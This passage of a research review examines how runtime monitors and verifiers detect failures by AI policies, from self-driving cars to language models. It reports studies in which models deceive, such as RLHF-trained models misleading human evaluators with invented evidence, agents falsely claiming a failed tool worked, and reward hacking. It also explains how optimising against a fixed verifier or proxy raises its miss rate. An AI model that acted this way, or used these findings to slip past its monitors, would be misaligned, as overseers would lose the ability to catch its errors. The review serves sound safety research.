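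Planting artificial bugs in a program is much less reliable, because the real bugs may be different. Popov and Strigini warn that even ranking several products by their coverage of planted bugs may give the wrong order. A driving company would face the same problem if it staged hazards to test its monitor. Even if each staged hazard were realistic, they might occur in different proportions from the network's own hazards.

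An estimate can also carry over to a new policy if the monitor catches every hazard of a certain type, because it then doesn't matter which hazards of that type the policy produces. The Simplex proof shows this for collisions with stationary obstacles, provided its model of the car and its measurements are right. Engineers are rarely certain of those conditions. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) studies pairs of components in which one is "possibly perfect". For example, if engineers are 95% sure that a monitor catches every hazard of some type, they should expect it to miss at most 5% of those hazards under any policy, provided their remaining doubt doesn't depend on the policy. This is an exception to the view that every error rate needs a new test, but it covers only hazards for which someone can make a strong argument that the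 monitor catches them all.

### The cost of testing after every update

An obvious objection is that developers retrain neural networks often, and testing the whole system each time would slow them down or discourage them from fixing known faults. Testing also takes longer as the policy improves, because hazards become rarer. To estimate a coverage of about 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company needs to observe about 370 hazards. If the network produces one hazard per 1,000 cases and each case lasts five seconds, that takes more than 500 hours of driving. A version with a tenth as many hazards would need more than 5,000 hours.

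Showing that serious accidents are rare takes far longer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than human drivers'. They assumed that engineers start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and used the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that. The first version needed about 69 million miles.

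How many more miles an updated version needs depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse than the first. If they are certain, all the old miles count and it needs no more. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed. The last figure is so high because the engineers no longer have direct grounds for believing that the car meets its original safety target, only a moderately strong belief that it is at least as safe as a version that did well.

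Terrosi and colleagues accept that testing the driver and monitor together at every change takes much more work than testing them separately. But they argue that separate testing relies on an assumption that their experiment shows can be false. They would welcome a strong argument that a better driver will never make the car less safe, because it would justify simpler tests. Without one, they say, a safety case cannot treat that outcome as impossible or even rare.

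I find this answer convincing about the short cut,

 a developer might reply, but not about a full test after every small change. The reply has some force. An update that alters the network's behaviour only in car parks gives little reason to repeat every motorway test. But the developer needs evidence that the change really is that limited, and the driver's own record cannot supply it. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, the stage 5 driver was clearly safer than the stage 2 driver in all four settings, so an engineer might well have been 99% sure that the update was no worse. With the monitor, the car crashed more often in all four.

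The same problem affects other methods that reuse old evidence. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses a vehicle's safe operation before a change to support claims about its safety afterwards, assuming the change is an improvement. That assumption has to hold for the driver and monitor together.

The weighted sum suggests a less expensive test. The company could run the new policy in simulation without the monitor, sort its hazards by type, and reuse the old detection rates for familiar types. In the example with types A and B, it would find that type B hazards had doubled and correctly predict 30 misses. It could then spend its testing budget on hazards that were new or had become more common. This works only if the detection rates within each type have stayed about the same, so the company would still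 need to check a sample of familiar hazards.

Retesting would also need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which count a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to interpret them cautiously. Updating the monitor along with the policy, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does for one of its systems, may improve coverage, but someone then has to measure the error rates of the new pair of monitor and policy.

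## How well does unfamiliarity track danger?

Retesting a monitor on each new policy takes hundreds of labelled hazards. A novelty detector, which scores how much a case differs from its reference data, needs none, so the driving company could start using one on the day the network takes over from the experts. Its alarms are useful only if dangerous cases look unfamiliar more often than safe ones do.

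### Familiar or unfamiliar, safe or dangerous

Any case the network produces falls into one of four groups:

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The car follows a lorry at the usual speed and distance | The car steers towards a cyclist at average speed and with an average gap |
| Unfamiliar | The car merges, with room to spare, into a gap that people would decline | The network mistakes a pale trailer for open sky and drives on |

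A novelty detector gives the right answer behind the lorry, and also at the trailer if the scene looks odd enough. It raises a false alarm at the merge and misses the danger to the cyclist.

Let u_H be the share of hazardous cases that look unfamiliar, and u_S the share of safe cases that do. These are the detector's coverage and false alarm rate. If a share h of all cases is hazardous, then:

P(hazardous | unfamiliar) = h u_H / (h u_H + (1 − h) u_S)

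Suppose that, of the earlier 100 hazards in 100,000 cases, 80% look unfamiliar, as do 5% of the safe cases. The detector flags 80 hazards and 4,995 safe cases, so about 1.6% of its alarms are real. That is 16 times the hazard rate across all cases, and reviewers may find the alarms worth checking. Now suppose the network drives so differently from people that 40% of its safe cases look unfamiliar. The detector flags the same 80 hazards and 39,960 safe cases, so only 0.2% of its alarms are real, twice the overall rate. If 80% of safe cases look unfamiliar too, a flagged case is no more likely to be a hazard than any other.

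### Move 37

The board game Go gives a clean example of unfamiliar but good behaviour, because the rules stay the same when the player changes. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo had first learned from experts' games which moves people find plausible, then improved by playing against itself. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

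AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol had a 1 in 10,000 probability of being played by a human professional. A monitor that learned from professionals' play and flagged any move with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would have flagged it. The monitor would also have flagged Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which was equally improbable and led to his only win of the match. Many terrible moves are just as improbable, because professionals do not play them either.

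*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how novelty relates to quality across 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, which gives a more general picture than two famous moves can. For each move, a superhuman Go program estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's own choice. A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game.

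Before superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points. By the same estimates, a novel move after the change was about half a percentage point better than a familiar move before it. So novelty used to be a weak sign of a worse move, and it became much weaker once people could study with stronger players. A monitor calibrated on games from before 2016 would have kept treating novelty as a warning. But these are averages over all moves, so we can't tell from them whether the rare disastrous move became easier or harder to spot.

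### Seventy-four policies and a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, comes closer to a test of monitoring. It compares policies with a trusted policy using two similar measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. The benchmark has 74 policies across five tasks. One of the researchers labelled 38 problematic and 36 acceptable, based on how well they served the true goal, and left out ambiguous policies, which should make the test easier.

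| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon AUROC | Mean Hellinger AUROC | Range of Hellinger AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
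| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

On the epidemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did worse than guessing. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, and it ranked 19 of them (45.2%) correctly. The range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 correctly, but did badly on another task where the mean did fairly well. An operator would have needed labelled hazards to know which detector to choose, and the main attraction of the approach was that it avoided the need for such labels.

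Even the good scores are based on few policies. The 88.9% comes from comparing nine problematic policies with three acceptable ones. On the first task in the table, each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.824. A detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, because seven of them were problematic.

The third task shows how suddenly behaviour can change. A learned policy controls a car joining a motorway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but they reward high average speed. Smaller models let the car merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger models stop it on the ramp and leave it there. For example, 21 cars might average 22 metres per second if the car merged. If it stopped instead, the other 20 could travel at 25, raising the average for all 21 to 23.8. The average commute would still get longer because the stopped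 car's passengers would be stuck.

This strategy appeared abruptly as the models got larger. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, and they found one under four of the nine flawed rewards they studied. A company that had watched a series of slightly smaller models would have had little warning. Despite the sharp change, both novelty detectors that averaged over time scored only a little above 50% on this task.

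Such failures may come partly from comparing actions, because in a long task, a small change of action in one state can make bad states much more likely later. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), policies for simulated diabetes treatment chose similar insulin doses but left patients with very different glucose levels. A detector that compared only the doses would have rated these policies as nearly the same. *Correlated Proxies* proposes comparing how often each policy visits each state instead.

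### Better behaviour can lie far from the trusted policy

Comparing visited states does not by itself separate improvements from exploits. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds. In each, they had a safe policy, a better policy trained on the true goal, and a reward-hacking policy that exploited a flaw in the observed reward. They scored each policy as:

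score = observed reward − λ × distance from the safe policy

They then checked whether any positive penalty λ would rank the better policy first. Suppose the safe policy earns 10 at a distance of 0, the better one earns 14 at a distance of 4, and the hacking one earns 30 at a distance of 8. The better policy beats the safe one only if λ is below (14 − 10)/4 = 1, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above (30 − 14)/(8 − 4) = 4, so no penalty ranks it first. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 30 instead, a penalty of 0.8 would work.

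The test used two measures of distance and two ways of making the policies partly random, with ten training runs for each grid world. In the world where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no penalty worked in any run. A working penalty existed in at most 30% of runs in a world about watering tomatoes, and in 0 to 60% in one about moving a box. The best results, 40% to 100%, came from a world with a supervisor who is sometimes absent.

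This is a harder test than a monitor faces, because a large enough false reward can outweigh any reasonable penalty. In the example with distances of 4 and 8, a monitor that ignored reward and raised an alarm above 6 would separate the two policies perfectly. But nobody could find that threshold from the safe policy alone, and a threshold just above the safe policy's variation would flag both policies.

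### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

The broadest evidence about novel hazards comes from language models. Commercial safety classifiers are trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure. In their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), they set each monitor's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, then counted the failures it caught.

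The researchers also combined the classifier with two novelty detectors. One uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts each token (a word or part of a word), on average across the conversation. The other applies the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's internal activity. The combined score is the classifier's score plus a weight times the novelty score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce coverage of familiar failures, without tuning it on the new kinds of failure.

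The table shows coverage for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Classifier | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Subtly steering users into harming themselves | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming (reasoning about a hidden harmful goal) | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
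| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Claiming that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average coverage rose from 38.8% for the classifier to 45.7% with both novelty detectors. Those averages include the familiar failures in the first row. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, average coverage rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so most hazards of those kinds still went undetected.

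A simpler change gave much of the same improvement. Without the detectors, the classifier's reported average rose from 38.8% to 44.1% when it was allowed to raise false alarms on 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%. The detectors look better in a comparison of model sizes. In another model family, Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a plain classifier about 20 times as large.

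The classifier's score for steering users into harm may overstate how well it detects unfamiliar failures. Feng and colleagues used another language model to check the training data for the excluded kinds of failure. It flagged this kind in 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations, more than any other. They attribute most such matches to the checking model's mistakes, but if some were real, the failure was not entirely new to the classifier.

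MOOD varies the kind of failure and, in several of the test sets, the kind of request, but not the strength of the agent. A weak assistant and a strong one can both lie about a failed tool, so these results do not show how coverage would change as the agent improved.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The classifier alone raised no false alarms on them. Adding the perplexity detector raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector raised it to 98.4%. Yet this monitor caught only 1.8% of the code with security holes. On these two sets of conversations, unfamiliarity therefore tracked danger almost exactly in reverse.

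Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced its false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, while its average coverage stayed at 44.8%. This probably worked because the detector's formula divides by how much the reference data vary in each direction. English conversations presumably varied very little in whatever direction distinguishes Swahili, so even 20 examples could add enough variation to shrink the distances.

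Suppose 5% of a service's safe conversations are in Swahili and the rest are familiar. Out of 100,000 safe conversations, the classifier alone flags 950. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raises this to 5,870, and the 20 examples bring it down to 1,330.

Somebody still has to notice each harmless novelty and confirm that it is harmless. This is easy for a language, because a translator can read the conversations. It would be harder for an unfamiliar driving manoeuvre, because the company is trying to find out whether the manoeuvre is safe. The repair could also make dangerous cases look familiar. The unchanged coverage figure does not rule this out, because MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations.

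### Training on more kinds of failure

Developers could instead train the classifier on a wider range of hazards, so that fewer are novel. Feng and colleagues tested whether this also helps with kinds of hazard that are still missing from the training data. For each of the seven kinds, they trained a classifier on the original data plus the other six kinds. For the Gemma model in the table above, average coverage of the missing kind was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original classifier and 39.2% for the version with both novelty detectors.

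Part of the improvement came from similarity between the test sets. A classifier that learns to recognise hidden tool use will do better on lies about failed tools. To control for this, the researchers trained separate classifiers, each with only one extra kind of failure, and counted a hazard as caught if any of the six relevant classifiers flagged it. If variety itself helps a classifier generalise, the single classifier trained on all six kinds should beat the group of six.

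| Missing kind | Any of six separate classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Steering users into harm | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme flattery | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden use of tools | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Lies about tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The single classifier did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, and about the same or worse on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some new failures but not reliably. The comparison may understate the value of variety, because each of the six classifiers could raise false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier had to stay at 1%. Both arrangements missed almost all of the insecure code.

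### Why some hazards look ordinary

Averaging perplexity over a conversation can hide hazards that involve only a few surprising tokens. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a new playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Almost every word could have come from a normal exchange. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, and ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 5 while surprising ones have 25. Five surprising tokens raise the average only from 5 to 5.25, whereas a flattering reply with 100 of them raises it to 10. This matches what Feng and colleagues found when they examined individual tokens: perplexity helped detect flattery, which ran through the whole reply, but not lies about tools.

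Averaging can dilute the effect of a brief road hazard on the score in the same way. The company could use the highest momentary score instead, but then a single harmless oddity, such as a plastic bag blowing past, could set off an alarm.

A monitor's internal features can also lose the difference that matters. Training rewards a classifier only for representing distinctions that help it sort its training examples, so it can lose others. When Feng and colleagues mapped the internal activity of their largest Qwen classifier, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Flattery and steering users into harm fell along the same line, so the Mahalanobis detector added relatively little for them. If a driving monitor represents a pale trailer and open sky identically, the distance between their representations is zero, and no threshold can separate them.

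Being off the line did not ensure good coverage either. Insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools were far from it, and the detector improved coverage of them in relative terms. But coverage had started near zero, and for that model the detector still caught less than 4% of each.

Some failures produce few warning signs because they end quickly. An agent that confidently does the wrong thing and stops can look much like one that has finished the job. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the alarms caught 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, where a failing agent tended to keep going without making progress. They caught 22% of failures in browser tasks, and none in tasks such as editing a document, where failing runs ended early with nothing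 irregular.

### Robots: a good ranking and a poor alarm

Novelty detectors have had similarly modest results in robot experiments. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five of them on a real robot, varying the tasks but keeping the same general-purpose policy, π0.5. Their balanced accuracy, the average of coverage and the share of safe or successful runs not flagged, was 54% to 64% on tasks from the training data and 55% to 70% on new tasks. Guessing gives 50%. A detector at 64% might catch 64% of failures while raising false alarms on 36% of successes.

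A detector trained on failures can rank cases far better than this and still be a bad alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Working in simulation, they kept the policy fixed and changed the environment by altering only the policy's images. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100.

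They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict imminent failures from the model's internal activity. On failed runs with the black rectangle, the best probe picked out the last 15 or so steps before a failure with an AUROC of 97.2%. A rival method, which slightly altered the image several times and measured how much the robot's chosen actions varied, scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. When they shook the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 68.9%.

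Even the probe with an AUROC of 97.2% did not yield a usable alarm. Steps just before a failure are rare, and AUROC does not reflect that. Suppose they make up 3% of all steps, and a threshold catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. Then out of 10,000 steps, 240 alarms are correct and 485 are false, a precision of 33%. Mahato and Ren report an average precision of about 35% across thresholds for the same probe.

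They also set a threshold that 95% of steps in runs with unaltered images stayed below, and required two high scores in a row before a warning began. The probe still started 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some may have been justified, because unaltered runs can fail too. If 43 of the 100 runs failed, as in the first test, and each failure justified one warning, about 290 of the 332 warnings would have been false. A robot that stopped for each warning would be interrupted often.

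These figures probably overstate how well the probe works. Training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised situations it had seen before. The researchers also set the threshold using the same runs on which they counted the warnings. And since the probe learned from examples of failure, its AUROC is evidence that the model's internal activity contains warning signs, but not that unfamiliarity is one of them. Mahato and Ren make the same distinction, noting that an unusual view may be harmless while a familiar one may come just before a failure.

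### Evidence that would settle the question

For each domain, the company needs to know u_H and u_S under the policy it intends to use. It could run the network in simulation without letting the monitor intervene, record which cases end in harm, and only then score how unfamiliar each case was. This would fill in all four cells of the table at the start. Reviewers have to label each case by its outcome. If they decide whether a case is hazardous partly by how strange it looks, unfamiliarity will seem to predict danger whether or not it does.

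The familiar cases need checking too, because a company that reviews only what its detector flags can learn how many alarms are false but not how many hazards it missed. Spot checks help only a little when hazards are rare. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 random unflagged cases and find no hazards. They can be 95% confident only that the hazard rate among unflagged cases is below 0.1%. If there are 95,000 such cases, they could still contain up to about 95 hazards, nearly all of the 100 in the driving example.

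If the company already has a monitor, such as a distance rule or a classifier, it should also compare adding the novelty detector with lowering that monitor's threshold. It could lower the threshold until the monitor alone raises as many false alarms as the combination does, on the new policy's safe cases as well as the old one's. The detector is worth adding only if the combination catches more hazards at that point. MOOD's main results make this comparison only partly, because they hold false alarms equal at 1% on familiar conversations but not on unfamiliar ones such as the Swahili set.

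To test whether the link between unfamiliarity and danger changes as the agent gets stronger, a study would have to vary the agent's strength while keeping the situations and kinds of hazard comparable. The five-stage driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues has a suitable design, since every version of the driver faced the same 2,400 scenarios. Researchers could fit a novelty detector to an early version's safe driving, apply it to recordings of the later versions, and count crashes by type. If the share of safe driving that looked unfamiliar rose with each version while the share of crashes that did so stayed flat or fell, novelty alarms would be getting less useful as the driver improved. If most of the new crashes looked unfamiliar and most of the safe driving did not, that would be much stronger evidence for using such alarms in driving than any of the Go, robot or language-model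 results.

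## Are a stronger policy's failures harder to recognise?

A more capable agent may make the same kinds of mistake as a weaker one but surround them with better work, making them harder for a monitor to spot. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes late in its driver's training, but their data do not show whether those crashes were harder to detect. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can give many models the same problems and check the answers.

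### Fifteen models checking each other's work

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran such a test with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model acted both as a generator, which solves problems, and as a verifier, which reads a solution, writes out its reasoning and judges whether the solution is correct, without seeing the right answer. The problems covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in natural language (901), such as working out what follows from a short passage.

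Their true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and their true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. If a wrong solution counts as a hazard and a rejection as an alarm, then:

false alarm rate = 1 − true positive rate

miss rate = 1 − true negative rate

As the generators got stronger, the verifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. In most pairings, the verifier accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and the share approached 100% for the strongest generators. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three domains.

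Strong models tend to fail only on hard problems, which could have distorted the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the verifier's misses only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per generator for each problem. All the generators were compared on the same problems with the same verifier.

Some of the rise could still come from mistakes in the marking. Suppose the markers wrongly fail 1% of correct solutions. If a model is right half the time, only about 1% of the solutions marked as failed are correct. If it is right 95% of the time, about 16% are, and a verifier that rightly accepts them appears to have missed errors. But if the verifier actually missed 32% of errors from both models, this effect would raise its measured miss rate for the stronger one to only about 43%, far below 83%.

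The fall in false alarms may not last in practice, because people tend to give stronger agents harder work. The verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, often because they had tried to solve the problem themselves and failed. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5 itself.

As with the driving policies, a higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more undetected errors. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and its successor gets 10 wrong. With miss rates of 32% and 83%, the verifier lets through 16 wrong answers from the older model and about 8 from the successor. It would let through more from the successor only if the successor got at least 20 problems wrong.

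However, the operator may badly underestimate how many errors the newer model makes. The verifier catches fewer than 2 errors, down from 34. An operator who assumed that it still caught 68% of errors would estimate that the newer model made two or three, when it made 10.

### Fewer surface errors

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weaker generators' failures are easier to detect because they contain surface errors, which the paper defines as contradictions, slips in arithmetic or basic facts, and missing final answers. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those pairs as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early and then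 reason consistently from that mistake, so nothing later in the solution contradicts it.

A larger test of this explanation used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for surface errors in 98,782 wrong solutions. It found them less often in solutions from stronger generators. This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini may have the same weakness as the verifiers. If polished solutions make errors harder for language models to notice, it would have found fewer surface errors in those solutions even if they contained just as many.

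GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the generators improved. On natural-language reasoning, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o. Verifiers that reasoned at length also caught fewer errors from stronger generators. This is consistent with the difficulty weaker verifiers had with leading models' olympiad solutions.

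### Getting better at the task and getting past the monitor

Zhou and colleagues did not train any generator to produce outputs that a verifier would accept. Such training, or selecting outputs that a monitor scores highly, can raise the monitor's miss rate even if the agent gets no better at the task.

Suppose an agent solves a problem correctly in one attempt out of five, and a verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent submits its first attempt, 80% of submissions are wrong, and the verifier misses 5% of those. Now suppose an equally skilled agent privately checks its attempts with the same verifier and submits only a solution that passes. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones pass, so one submission in six is wrong. The verifier misses all of these wrong submissions, because the agent has already discarded every error the verifier could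 catch.

Training can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) used a toy task with five numbers as input. A correct response had to contain an unbroken run of the five numbers produced by doubling each input number and adding 5. For the input 1, 2, 5, 3, 8, the run is 7, 9, 15, 11, 21. They trained a verifier on responses from a base policy, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy to score well with that verifier. The verifier was less accurate on the new policy's responses than on the base policy's.

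When the base policy's responses were made less diverse, they were easier for the verifier to judge, but it did poorly on the optimised policy's responses. A company that tested its monitor only on held-out data from the source policy could therefore be most confident in a monitor that would do poorly on the stronger policy.

The experiment used an artificial task and a small, old model. Overall accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms, but misses seem more likely because the training rewarded responses that the verifier overrated. The new policy also got better at the task, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the decline in accuracy came from that improvement and how much came from optimising against the verifier.

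### Reward model over-optimisation

An older experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured the effect of increasing optimisation pressure on reward models, which predict people's preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model to score well with a fixed proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

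The experiments optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to write answers that the proxy scores highly. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

To describe the curves, they measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the initial one, using the KL divergence between them in natural-log units, called nats. With d as the square root of this divergence, the fitted curves are:

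gold score with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The initial policy scores zero. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this reduction to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

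For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, and the square root of this, d, is 2.43. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The gold score peaks at 1.00 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes only about 148 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 0.66, although the proxy's score for the chosen answer is higher than before. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

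One question in the study asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Not every question followed the average curve, and on this one the gold score recovered with many more answers.

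When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger model did not exploit the proxy more. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence that the pressure on a fixed monitor matters separately from the agent's strength. But it comes from only two model sizes, both very weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues warned that more capable systems might actively manipulate the proxy, in which case their curves might no longer apply.

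*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It also reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. It is less clear how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they did not identify an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

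### Human judges before and after training

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of a human judge, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with a reward model replacing the people. In the study, people judged outputs from models with about 7 billion parameters before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced them.

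On one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, given the model's argument for one of them. On the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In the study, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts, which in monitoring is called a miss.

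| Task and training signal | Miss rate, before and after | Overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely improved at either task, so these results are more about pressure than strength. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, which rules out a change in the questions as the cause. The evaluators did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the questions with both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

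The trained models' wrong answers to the questions were harder to catch because their made-up evidence was more convincing and their arguments contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were also harder to catch, because they were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, yet it was much harder to catch than a faulty program by the untrained model that passed 58.3%.

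Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained on approval. At face value, this suggests that the flawed training signal contributed more to misleading people than the training itself did.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators did make these errors with the models they saw, but the sizes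 of the increases are not a reliable guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

### Lie detectors and larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found a more favourable trend. The study used a lie detector, a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity, to decide which training examples needed careful review. Each example paired a truthful response with a deceptive one. Flagged responses went to a reliable but expensive reviewer, and the rest went to a cheap reviewer whom lies could fool.

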